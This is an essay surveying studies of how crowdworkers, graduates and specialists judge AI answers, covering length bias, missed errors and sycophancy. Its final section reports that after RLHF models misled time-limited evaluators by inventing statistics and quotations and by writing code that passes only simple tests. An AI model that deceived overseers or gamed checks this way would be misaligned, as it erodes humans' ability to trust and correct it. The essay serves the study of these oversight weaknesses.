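Experiments that vary the confidence of AI answers and compare experts in the relevant field with crowdworkers are hard to find. *Generics in science communication* comes fairly close to this design. Laypeople, scientists and language models rated scientific conclusions in several wordings, including plain general claims and versions hedged with "might" or "the study suggests". Hedged claims were rated less credible than plain ones (b = -0.14), while claims in the past tense were rated slightly more credible (b = 0.05).

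Those estimates control for each rater's group but are averages over the groups, so we can't tell from them whether scientists penalised hedging less than laypeople did. The raters also judged the credibility of single claims rather than choosing between two answers. A scientist could reasonably find a hedged claim less credible as a general statement and still prefer an answer that hedges it, if the evidence is thin.

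Another experiment, *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, compared levels of expertise but didn't vary tone. A beginner, an advanced and an expert evaluator judged 70 answers by physicians and 70 by a chatbot to questions about drug treatment. The expert reported factual errors in 55.7% of the chatbot's answers, the beginner in 45.7% and the advanced evaluator in 32.9%. The expert also reported the most errors in the physicians' answers, so a stricter standard may explain part of the difference. There appears to have been only one evaluator at each level, so the difference could equally reflect the individuals rather than their expertise.

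All three preferred the physician's answer at least 97% of the time, even though they often disagreed about which answers contained errors. A beginner and an expert can therefore produce almost the same preference labels when one answer is clearly better overall. Differences in expertise should matter more when the worse answer looks as good as the better one, a situation that confident wording helps create.

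## Crowdworkers and graduates ranking answers with planted errors

Hosking and colleagues used their own labels as the correct ones, so they couldn't see what those labels missed. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) avoided this problem by planting errors in the answers. They then gave the same comparisons to crowdworkers and to a group they called experts.

### Twelve versions of each answer

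The researchers kept 40 of 80 questions from an existing chatbot test, covering general knowledge, common sense and hypothetical situations. They dropped the maths, coding and estimation questions because checking the answers takes specialised knowledge or extra effort, and the creative writing questions because judging the answers is partly a matter of taste. One of the remaining questions asks for the most effective ways to deal with stress.

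GPT-4 answered each question in six ways: correctly, with one minor factual error, with about three minor errors, with about three major errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. It wrote each of these at about 100 words and again at about 50, for 12 answers per question. The researchers then read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended flaws.

The minor errors are mostly wrong numbers and made-up names. One answer about stress recommends sleeping for ten hours and meditating with a professional called John Zen. The major errors are much cruder, as in another answer that recommends ten cups of coffee a day, at least five hours of Netflix, and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

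Twelve versions make 66 pairs, which gives 5,280 comparisons across 40 questions and both orders of presentation. The crowdworkers were 377 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, each with a strong record on at least 5,000 earlier tasks. They picked the better answer or declared a tie, and had to wait 20 seconds before submitting.

The 20 "experts" each held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. They were not selected for knowledge of stress or any other subject in the questions, so "graduates" describes them better, although some of the crowdworkers probably had degrees too. Because graduates cost more to hire, they judged only 200 of the comparisons. Each spent about two minutes on each of ten comparisons, following the same instructions as the crowdworkers.

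### From Elo ratings to win rates

Wu and Aji summarised the choices with Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each version starts at 1000 points and gains or loses points after every comparison. If two versions have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A is:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1. After each comparison, A's rating changes by $K(S_A - E_A)$, where $S_A$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Wu and Aji set K to 32, so if two versions are both rated 1000 before a comparison, the winner rises to 1016 and the loser drops to 984.

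The expected score has the same form as the Bradley-Terry probability, with about 174 Elo points equal to one unit of reward. It counts each tie as half a win, so it differs from a win rate when there are ties. An expected score of 59% could mean 59 wins and 41 losses, or 39 wins, 40 ties and 21 losses. The crowdworkers and the graduates both declared more ties than the language models that judged the same answers.

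Here are the published ratings of the long and short versions that bear most on accuracy:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, long | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor error, long | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor errors, long | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major errors, long | 1025 | 892 |
| Correct, short | 970 | 1029 |

The groups differ most over major errors. The crowd's 66-point gap between the long correct answer and the long one with several major errors implies that the correct answer wins about 59% of the time. The graduates' 270-point gap implies about 83%. When the long answer has several minor errors instead, the figures are 58% for the crowd and 69% for the graduates.

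With a single minor error, the graduates' advantage almost disappears. The correct answer wins about 52% of the time with the crowd and 54% with the graduates. Annotators can catch minor errors of this kind, though. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) put one to three wrong names, numbers or dates into one of two long answers. Three annotators picked the intended answer about 77% of the time on average when they didn't declare a tie. Counting ties as half would lower that figure, so it may not be far from the graduates' 69%.

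The graduates' figures are much less certain than the crowd's. Their 200 comparisons were spread over 66 pairs, or about three per pair, so the 83% is mostly inferred from how each version did against the other ten. This assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C by a predictable margin. In *Elo Uncovered*, Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in simulations that Elo ratings don't always recover the right ranking, especially when two models are nearly equal. They also found that the order of the comparisons can change the result, but Wu and Aji dealt with this by averaging over 10,000 random orders.

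With about 33 comparisons per version, a gap between two of the graduates' ratings could easily be off by 100 points or more. The 270-point gap is large enough to remain despite an error of that size. It may even be an underestimate, because ratings start at 1000 and 33 comparisons are probably too few for them to spread out fully. The difference between 52% and 54% is too small to be meaningful.

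### Length against accuracy

Both groups preferred longer answers, and this preference could outweigh a mistake. A long answer with one minor error beat a short correct one about 65% of the time among both crowdworkers (Elo ratings of 1074 and 970) and graduates (1137 and 1029).

As the errors get worse, the groups separate. Here is how often each long answer beats the correct short one:

| Errors in the long answer | Crowdworkers | Graduates |
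|---|---|---|
| One minor | 65% | 65% |
| Several minor | 59% | 49% |
| Several major | 58% | 31% |

Several minor errors roughly cancelled the benefit of another 50 words for the graduates, and major errors more than cancelled it, whereas even several major errors didn't cancel it for the crowdworkers. The graduates' 65% is a rough estimate, with a plausible range of about 45% to 80%, so its exact match with the crowdworkers' figure is partly luck. Still, the graduates showed no sign of resisting length better than the crowdworkers when the error was small.

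Training would teach the assistant this preference. A gap of 104 to 108 Elo points is about 0.6 units of reward. If an assistant starts out equally likely to give either answer, then under the formula from Shapira and colleagues with β = 5, training would make it give the longer answer with the error about 95% of the time. The result would be almost the same whether the developer had paid crowdworkers or graduates for the labels.

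These raters were not obviously wrong, however. Wu and Aji point out that the criteria included "the level of detail", and longer answers are usually more detailed. Someone who wants advice about stress may also get more from a 100-word answer with an invented name than from a flawless 50-word one. A preference for the long answer with major errors is harder to defend.

Wu and Aji counted choices by length and report that the graduates showed the least bias towards longer answers. But the ratings suggest that the graduates favoured length more than the crowd did. Across the six kinds of answer, the long version beat its own short version by an average of 154 points with the graduates and 93 with the crowd, which correspond to win rates of about 71% and 63%. The graduates' more frequent ties may explain part of the discrepancy, and their small sample may explain the rest. I wouldn't conclude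 from this study that education protects raters against a bias towards length.

Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues (2020) similarly found, in *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay?*, that text length affected highly trained raters' essay marks even after accounting for the writers' language proficiency.

Professional experience doesn't remove the preference for longer answers either. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, asked 51 practising lawyers to compare legal documents that a model had written at three levels of quality. The better documents were usually longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which was longer, and returning lawyers judged 300 of these new pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better document was associated with its length. They stress that this needn't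 be bias, because careful legal work includes exceptions and details that take up space.

Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, found that clinicians also tended to prefer the longer of two medical answers. In 5,168 comparisons, length, clarity and completeness predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R² of 0.59 and 0.55, where higher means a better fit). All five features together reached only 0.73, so the two sets largely overlap in what they predict. Clinicians chose an answer they had scored as less accurate in only 2.1% of cases. Length may therefore matter mainly when they see no difference in accuracy, or it may already have influenced their accuracy scores.

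Neither the study of lawyers nor the study of clinicians had a lay comparison group, so they can't show whether professionals prefer longer answers more or less than other people do.

### Accuracy, helpfulness and language

A single choice doesn't show why a rater preferred an answer. Wu and Aji therefore ran another version in which raters said separately which answer was more accurate, more helpful and better written. All three questions appeared on the same screen.

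Crowdworkers barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones even when asked only about accuracy. Their accuracy ratings were 963 for the correct short answer and 955 for the short one with several major errors, which means they favored the two almost equally. This counts against the idea that they noticed the errors but cared more about something else. The graduates did better, and their accuracy ratings resembled their overall ratings. Wu and Aji interpret this similarity as a sign that the graduates prioritized accuracy when making a single overall choice.

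But length affected the accuracy ratings too. Raters should have found the correct long and short answers about equally accurate, since neither contains errors. Instead, crowdworkers judged the long one more accurate about 63% of the time, and graduates did so 69% of the time (1180 against 1040). The graduates also rated the long answer with one minor error as more accurate than the correct short answer, by 1090 to 1040, though that gap is small enough to be chance.

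When judging "helpfulness", the graduates preferred long answers much more strongly than the crowdworkers did. The correct long answer beat the correct short one about 79% of the time with the graduates and 59% with the crowdworkers. The graduates also scored the long answer with several major errors slightly higher than the correct short one, 1015 to 979. If a labelling guide tells educated raters to choose the more helpful answer, they may reward length more than crowdworkers would.

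Factual errors also affected the language ratings. Among the graduates, bad grammar lowered the long correct answer's language rating by 117 points, and several major factual errors lowered it by 99, although the researchers hadn't planted any language mistakes in those answers. The graduates seem to have let their general impression of an answer affect its language rating, much like the crowdworkers studied by Hosking and colleagues, who reported false statements in answers that were merely irrelevant.

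Putting all three questions on one screen may have made this worse. Wu and Aji tried both arrangements with GPT-4 as the judge. The correct long answer led the correct short one by 42 points when they asked about accuracy in a separate prompt, and by 138 when they asked all three questions at once, close to the graduates' 140. They didn't try separate questions with people, so we can only guess that this would help human raters too.

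### Agreement between the groups

On the 200 comparisons that both groups judged, the crowdworkers and the graduates agreed only slightly more often than they would by chance (kappa 0.08). If wins for A, wins for B and ties were equally common, two raters choosing at random would agree 33% of the time, and two raters with a kappa of 0.08 would agree about 39% of the time. The graduates' agreement with GPT-4 was also only slightly above chance (kappa 0.09).

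The low kappa could come from a disagreement between experts and lay people or from random noise within each group. We can't tell which without knowing how often two graduates agreed with each other, which Wu and Aji don't report. Many of their pairs are also close in quality, such as two correct answers that differ only in a few spelling mistakes.

Later data suggests that much of it is noise. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of answers. The two experts gave different labels 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups chose opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. These pairs are probably easier, so the figure for the whole dataset may be higher.

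The graduates tended to favour whichever answer appeared second. Wu and Aji showed each pair in both orders, which largely stops this bias from favouring one version, but the bias still adds noise to individual labels.

### What care and education could explain

One part of Wu and Aji's paper has the heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" Their evidence supports preferring the graduates when answers contain serious errors, but it doesn't show that the graduates knew more about the subjects. The researchers chose questions that the general public could judge, which removed most of the cases where specialised knowledge would help. For example, almost anyone can tell that something is wrong with a recommendation to drink ten cups of coffee for stress.

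A simpler explanation is that the graduates read more carefully. Most people need nearly a minute to read two long answers, which total about 200 words. The graduates spent about two minutes, while a crowdworker could submit after 20 seconds. The paper doesn't report how long crowdworkers typically took, so this is a guess, but it fits with the graduates' advantage being largest for the most obvious errors.

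Random clicking can't fully explain the crowd's results. Suppose 29% of the crowd's judgements followed the graduates' pattern and the rest were coin flips. The correct long answer would then beat the one with major errors about 59% of the time, which matches the actual result. But the long answer with one minor error would beat the correct short one only about 54% of the time, and it actually won 65% of the time. It seems more likely that many crowdworkers skimmed the answers and picked the one that looked fuller. In terms of the earlier formula, (1 - k) × s, they would have caught few errors and then followed a cue.

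Education may have contributed too. A master's degree gives people practice in reading critically, and requiring one from an English-speaking country probably selected fluent readers. The graduates also belonged to a small dedicated team, which may have made them more conscientious. The study changed all of these at once, so to separate their effects, researchers would have to pay crowdworkers to spend two minutes on each pair, or give the graduates the crowd's conditions. If the extra time closed most of the gap, a developer could improve its labels without hiring graduates.

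The experiment is indirect evidence about agreeable or confident answers, because none of the questions stated a user's opinion and the researchers didn't vary how assertive the answers sounded. They did vary length, which can also sway raters, and the ratings suggest it swayed the graduates at least as much as the crowdworkers. The graduates did better because they were better at noticing errors. That should also help them with a sycophantic answer that contains an obvious mistake, but there is less reason to expect it to help when finding the flaw takes real knowledge of the subject.

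## Specialists judging answers in their own field

Wu and Aji's graduates judged questions that almost anyone could answer, so knowing a subject was unlikely to help them. Subject knowledge could matter more in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, for which Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) took questions from seven fields and hired people with a degree in the relevant field to compare the answers.

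### Experts in seven fields

The questions came from two Reddit forums, one for simple explanations and one for history. For 75 questions, the experts compared a popular human answer with one from a GPT-3 model that predates ChatGPT. For another 65, they compared two human answers. Each time they chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining why.

All the experts had at least a bachelor's degree in their field and some experience working in it, for example as a teacher. Of 35 people who took a paid trial, only 13 both qualified and wanted to continue. They reported spending 15 to 30 minutes on each question and earned $3.25 per question.

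The table shows how often the experts preferred the model's answer to the human one. The counts follow from the published percentages and the number of questions and experts in each field.

| Field | Experts | Preferred the model's answer | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 2 | 90% (18 of 20) | 0.40 |
| Law | 1 | 90% (9 of 10) | none |
| Physics | 2 | 65% (13 of 20) | 0.50 |
| Computing | 1 | 60% (6 of 10) | none |
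| Biology | 3 | 53% (16 of 30) | 0.52 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 50% (5 of 10) | none |
| History | 3 | 24% (11 of 45) | 0.65 |

Xu and colleagues report an average preference of 61.8% for the model, with every field weighted equally. Weighting every judgement equally lowers the figure to about 54%, because history has the most judgements.

The figures for single fields are very uncertain. One lawyer who chose the model's answer 9 times out of 10 could have a long-run rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and another lawyer might have different standards. In fields with two or three experts, the experts often disagreed. Xu and colleagues don't treat this disagreement as a failure, arguing that experts weigh qualities such as completeness and clarity differently and that a single overall choice hides those differences.

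We can't tell from these choices whether the economists and the lawyer were swayed by anything. The researchers didn't establish which answers contained errors, so there is no false positive rate, and a GPT-3 answer may well have been better than a Reddit comment. Length may have played a part. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the experts' choices 68% of the time, but only 52 to 57% of the choices made by crowdworkers who rated answers for WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web. The model's longest answers were also in economics and law, with medians of 105 and 112 words, against 61 to 91 in the other fields. With only seven fields, this could be a coincidence, and the crowdworkers judged different answers. Still, these results don't support the idea that experts care less about length.

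Xu and colleagues then compared 50 of the experts' explanations with 50 from the WebGPT crowdworkers. The experts mentioned factual correctness in 36 and the crowdworkers in 20. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' explanations and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Ease of understanding was the most common deciding factor in both groups, and equally common in each. The crowdworkers more often cited conciseness or specific details, which are easier to judge without knowing the subject.

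This suggests that experts think more about accuracy, but the comparison favours them. The experts' form had instructions to quote any false statements, explain what was wrong and say whether each answer covered the whole question. Their explanations averaged 174 words, compared with 46 for the crowdworkers, which left more room to mention any topic, including accuracy. People told to look for errors will probably find more of them, so the form may explain part of the difference.

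Valuing completeness can also lead an expert to reward a doubtful claim, because an answer that lists more causes looks more complete even if some of them are weak. One question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave a hormonal and an environmental cause (exposure to the sun) over one that gave a single theory. Yet the same expert wrote that genetics explains 95% of cases, and neither answer mentioned genetics.

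### Errors a rater can see and errors that need checking

In another pair, an expert noticed that an answer wrongly described blood thinners as breaking up clots. Anyone who knows what these drugs do can spot that mistake by reading the answer. To catch other errors, even an expert has to run the code, open the documentation or find the original source.

Whether an error is visible therefore depends partly on the rater. A doctor can see the one about blood thinners, while a crowdworker would have to look it up. Suppose a rater sees a share v of errors on reading and, by checking, catches a share c of the rest. The share caught, which was k in the earlier formula, is then:

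$$k = v + (1 - v)c$$

In an invented example, a specialist has v = 0.6 and a crowdworker has v = 0.2. If both check well enough to reach c = 0.5, they catch 80% and 60% of errors, respectively. If hardly anyone checks and c falls to 0.1, they catch 64% and 28%, so expertise matters more. If nearly all the errors are hidden, v might be 0.1 for the specialist and 0.05 for the crowdworker. With c back at 0.5, they then catch 55% and 52.5%.

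Many programming errors are hard to spot. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of the answers. Current models do much better, so the types of error are now more useful to know than the overall rate. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% involved misused or invented functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a programmer can often see at a glance.

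Some of the logic errors were also visible in the code. One example had a loop that would run only while a number was both below 0 and above 10. But another gradually reduced a variable until the program divided by zero, which is much easier to discover by running the program.

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones from Stack Overflow. Eleven were students and one was a software engineer, and they had three to eight years of programming experience. They are experts only in the loose sense that they practise the skill. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five of eight questions. They could search the web and run code, but couldn't consult Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question.

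The programmers preferred the human answer in 65.18% of the 56 comparisons. They rated the human answers 4.41 for correctness on a scale of 1 to 5, and ChatGPT's 3.21. Even so, they failed to recognise that 39.34% of the incorrect answers were wrong.

Of the ChatGPT answers the programmers preferred, 77.27% were wrong. However, the researchers had chosen five questions that ChatGPT got wrong and three that it got right, so someone who picked its answers without regard to correctness would have picked a wrong one about 62% of the time. The programmers preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so 77% isn't clearly different from 62%. The result does suggest that they weren't choosing ChatGPT mainly on the questions where it was right.

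Kabir and colleagues observed that participants often missed errors when checking would have meant running the code or reading long documentation. This fits the distinction between visible and hidden errors, although Kabir and colleagues don't report separate miss rates for the two. All the participants tested code from at least one answer, so they had the means to check. They may not have had time to check everything, since they spent only about four minutes on each pair.

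When asked why they had accepted wrong answers, 7 of the 12 programmers cited ChatGPT's logical-sounding explanations and its comprehensive, readable solutions. Four said they preferred its polite, well-structured language, and one said it felt "like it's trying to teach me something". In a larger sample of 2,000 questions, ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than the human ones on a measure of confident language and contained 10% fewer tentative words. The programmers may have been responding partly to assertive wording, but the experiment didn't vary the wording separately from the content, and people are not always right about what persuaded them.

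Six of the 12 participants blamed their own lack of expertise for missing errors, but Kabir and colleagues found no significant relationship between missing an error and the participant's stated familiarity with the topic. We would expect this result if everyone has to run the code to find the mistake. But a study this small would often find no significant relationship even if familiarity helped, especially since participants could skip topics they didn't know.

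### When the visible flaws disappear

If specialists resist poor answers because they can see what is wrong, they should resist less when the visible flaws are gone. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes close to testing this for literary writing. Human writers and AI models imitated well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. The judges were 516 college-educated general readers and 28 people from leading creative-writing programmes, who had also written the human excerpts but never judged their own.

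Some of the AI excerpts came from models given only instructions and examples, and others came from a version of ChatGPT with extra training on the author's complete works. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt as the better writing. The first row is calculated from the published odds ratios.

| AI excerpt | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted only | 27% | 57% |
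| Trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The trained writers firmly rejected the prompted text, while the general readers slightly preferred it. After the AI was trained further, both groups preferred its excerpts, the writers by a smaller margin. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which analyses majority votes, reports an even larger change among the experts, whose preference moved 45 percentage points towards AI writing, compared with 13 for general readers.

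Chakrabarty and colleagues link the writers' change of mind to the loss of recognisable AI habits, particularly clichés. Before the extra training, the higher an excerpt scored on an AI-detection program, the less the writers liked it. Measured stylistic features such as clichés explained 16% of this effect at first and almost none afterwards. Most of the effect therefore had another cause, and the extra training may simply have produced better writing. The task had no correct answer, so the writers' later choices can't be called wrong.

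The result still shows how much a specialist's advantage can depend on the material. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists earlier comparisons in which literary experts favoured human writing and ordinary readers favoured AI writing. The trained writers' reversal suggests that those experts were reacting to faults in particular texts rather than being hard to impress in general. Specialists could likewise lose their advantage in judging factual answers if developers train away the mistakes that specialists notice and leave the ones they miss.

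### Doctors, patients and other laypeople

Medical answers offer a better test because they can be wrong. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), four physicians first rated the accuracy of 150 answers from GPT-3. About 100 laypeople then judged a selection of these answers, mixed with answers by doctors, without knowing who had written them. They called 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the doctors' answers. The 87% is close to a false positive rate, although the physicians had doubted some of the "low-accuracy" answers without calling them wrong.

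One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI suggested that it might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A doctor answered no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube. A lung specialist should see the problem with the AI's answer immediately, despite the hedge, but a layperson could easily think the answer was careful.

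Physicians' ratings of the AI answers also depended on whether they knew the source. Six physicians who didn't know found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Three others who knew rated the AI's answers significantly lower. Some of the gap may reflect individual standards, but some may come from distrust of AI rather than errors they found. That would make the physicians' original ratings a less reliable measure of accuracy. Distrust of AI matters less for most preference labels, because raters usually compare two AI answers.

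Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, again found that laypeople made fewer distinctions than experts. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers by three newer models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT highest for accuracy and completeness and lowest for potential harm, while the laypeople gave all three models similarly good ratings. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. Training on lay preferences could therefore penalise some of the better answers.

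However, the physicians scored accuracy and harm, while the laypeople scored clarity, trustworthiness and how easy the advice was to act on. The laypeople might have rated the models a little further apart if they had scored accuracy. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's answers, which may have lowered its scores for completeness.

The physicians flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings for any model. They seem to have distinguished the models mostly by what was missing or poorly judged in their answers, such as how urgently the patient should seek care. That would fit the earlier suggestion that subject knowledge helps most in spotting omissions.

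*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) provides similar evidence from outside medicine, on advice for people whose abusers use technology against them. Experts rated some answers "perfect" and found flaws in others, but participants' confidence in the advice and how hard they thought it was to follow didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Only 22 answers were rated perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

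Specialists, however, sometimes rate a chatbot's answers more highly than patients do. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, gave GPT-4 the messages from 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and their doctors. Three oncologists and 20 cancer patients then rated the chatbot's and the doctors' replies. When the patient had asked for an explanation, for example of a test result, the oncologists rated the empathy of 76% of the chatbot's replies as great or excellent, compared with 6% of the doctors'. The 20 patients gave these ratings to 57% of the chatbot's replies and 62% of the doctors'.

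The groups also differed over messages about treatment decisions. The oncologists rated 97% of the chatbot's replies and 98% of the doctors' as fully accurate. The patients found only 51% of the chatbot's replies at least moderately trustworthy, compared with 93% of the doctors'. If the oncologists were right, the patients distrusted many accurate chatbot replies, so their distrust doesn't show that they had found its mistakes.

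The chatbot's errors came mainly from misread medical terms and outdated guidelines. An oncologist should be able to recognize a misread term, but will notice an outdated recommendation only if they know the current guideline or look it up. We can't tell from the study how many of these errors the oncologists missed, because replies with missed errors were counted as accurate.

In other comparisons, professionals and laypeople had similar preferences. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* describes a study of 195 online questions in which healthcare professionals preferred a chatbot's reply to a physician's in 78.6% of evaluations. The chatbot's replies were much longer. According to *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, lay online raters also found chatbot replies to such questions more empathic and of higher quality. Both groups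 may have been right, since physicians who answer strangers on a forum have little reason to write at length. But medical training didn't lead the professionals to prefer the shorter replies.

### Warm answers and agreement with the user

*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) found that therapists responded to AI answers much as laypeople did. The researchers took 90 questions from a public counselling site and paired a therapist's answer to each with one from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. The raters were 150 members of the public and 23 licensed therapists, nearly half of whom had more than ten years of experience. Nobody told them in advance that some answers came from AI. Both groups rated the AI answers higher for clarity, support, respect and overall appeal, and the therapists also found them more professionally acceptable.

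The therapists' preference is less certain than the public's because there were few therapists, and several of their results would not pass a strict correction for multiple tests. They clearly didn't lean against the AI answers, but the published results don't show whether they favoured them as strongly as the public did.

The AI answers were longer and more positive in tone than the therapists' answers. They also contained more hedging, so confident wording is unlikely to explain the preference. The researchers had checked all the answers for harmful content, which left the therapists few serious mistakes to catch. Their ratings show that clinical experience doesn't remove a liking for long, encouraging answers, but they don't show how therapists would react if such an answer gave bad advice.

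A reply can be warm without taking the user's side. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) measured comfort and endorsement separately in GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or seeking advice on Reddit. Endorsement mostly meant accepting the user's account of why something had happened or who was to blame. The model answered each post once as a friend, once as a therapist and once without a role. Both roles made its replies more comforting than having no role, but it endorsed users more as a friend and less as a therapist.

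Two people from a university counselling programme and 94 laypeople then marked which behaviours appeared in a sample of the replies. A majority of the laypeople identified 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both counsellors had marked (60%, with a margin of error from 42% to 75%). The laypeople rated the friend's and the therapist's replies as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 out of 4.

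This complicates the distinction between visible and hidden errors. Readers can spot endorsement in the text without looking anything up, but the laypeople missed much of it even though their form asked about it. Part of a specialist's advantage may therefore be a trained habit of looking for certain things, such as a reply that treats one side's account of a quarrel as complete.

The counsellors didn't find endorsement easy to identify either. Their agreement on it was only 0.40, compared with 0.80 on comforting behaviour. The 30 instances were those that both counsellors had marked, so they score 100% by construction, and the study doesn't show how often a single counsellor would miss one. Endorsement also isn't always a fault, since sometimes the other person really is to blame.

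Chi and colleagues didn't ask the counsellors which reply they preferred, so we don't know whether noticing the endorsement would have changed their choice. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that it always would. Raters described in the study as experts apparently noticed that GPT-4o was more sycophantic than the newer GPT-5, but still scored it slightly higher on almost every other quality.

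## Skilled evaluators working against a time limit

Lack of time may explain some of the errors that Kabir and colleagues' programmers missed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave skilled evaluators only a few minutes to judge a language model's output. They counted how many wrong outputs these evaluators accepted before and after the model went through RLHF.

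### Three minutes for a passage, ten for a program

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 35 native English speakers through the freelancing site Upwork. Most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Each saw a passage, a question about it, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words. Someone reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute would finish less than a fifth of that in three minutes.

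For the programming task, ten college students had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a given problem. All were experienced in Python, and most studied computer science or electronic engineering. They could write their own tests and run the code.

The paper calls these people experts only in a loose sense. The programmers practised the skill they were judging. The readers were good at reading and needed little other knowledge, because the passage contained the answer. The researchers had also removed some of the people who were easiest to fool. They dropped ten of the 45 readers after a training phase, mainly for very low accuracy and especially for agreeing blindly with the model. They also dropped ten of the 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness.

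Readers earned $3 for a right answer and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right with 75% confidence, $2 for answering "unsure" or being wrong with 75% confidence, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. A programmer with no idea whether a program worked would earn $5 on average by picking a side with full confidence, but only $2 by answering "unsure". As the researchers warn, this makes the programmers' stated confidence hard to interpret. It may also have raised the false positive rate a little, because the study counted "unsure" as a rejection and the bonuses discouraged that answer.

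### More wrong outputs accepted after RLHF

Wen and colleagues ran the reading experiment twice, once with a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments about passages and once with a reward model trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so they compare wrong outputs on the same questions.

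| Task | False positive rate, before and after RLHF | Share of all judgements that were wrong, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Judging by the sampling plan, each false positive rate is based on about 100 questions, so it could be off by about 10 points. The increases of 18 to 24 points are still too large to be due to chance. The error rate also rose for most evaluators, not just a few gullible ones: 71% of readers in the first version, 76% in the second, and nine of the ten programmers.

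After RLHF with the task-specific reward, readers were wrong more than half the time, worse than if they had flipped a coin, so the model's argument was leading them away from the right answer. Even before RLHF, they had accepted more than 40% of the wrong answers.

The readers used their full three minutes on both sets of outputs. The programmers, who had 600 seconds per program, spent an average of 540 on the earlier programs and 558 on the later ones, for which they also wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. These figures rule out laziness as the explanation. They also suggest that the deadline was holding the evaluators back, since people who are already using nearly all their time can't spend much longer on a harder case.

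### What made the wrong outputs convincing

On the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the later version did so more convincingly. In one example about free access to research journals, it supported a wrong answer with invented statistics and quotations from economic studies, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support its answer. The earlier version sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, which a reader could notice without opening the passage. The later version's arguments were more consistent, and their faulty reasoning was harder to spot.

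The programs changed in a similar way. Earlier wrong programs often contained a line that would obviously crash on unusual input, and evaluators looked for such lines first. Later ones had fewer such lines but were more tangled, with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on tests, and they only had time to write simple ones. One later program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set.

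In the formula from the previous section, k = v + (1 - v)c, the later outputs had a lower v because fewer of their errors were visible on reading. The deadline kept c low because checking for the rest takes time. The two effects make each other worse. An evaluator can catch a visible contradiction just by reading, whatever the deadline, but will miss an invented quotation if there is no time to search 4,000 words for it.

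The training reward for programs came close to targeting this weakness. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Wen and colleagues therefore rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, out of an average of 34. The correlation between this reward and the evaluators' judgements was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation of 0.63 between different evaluators' judgements.

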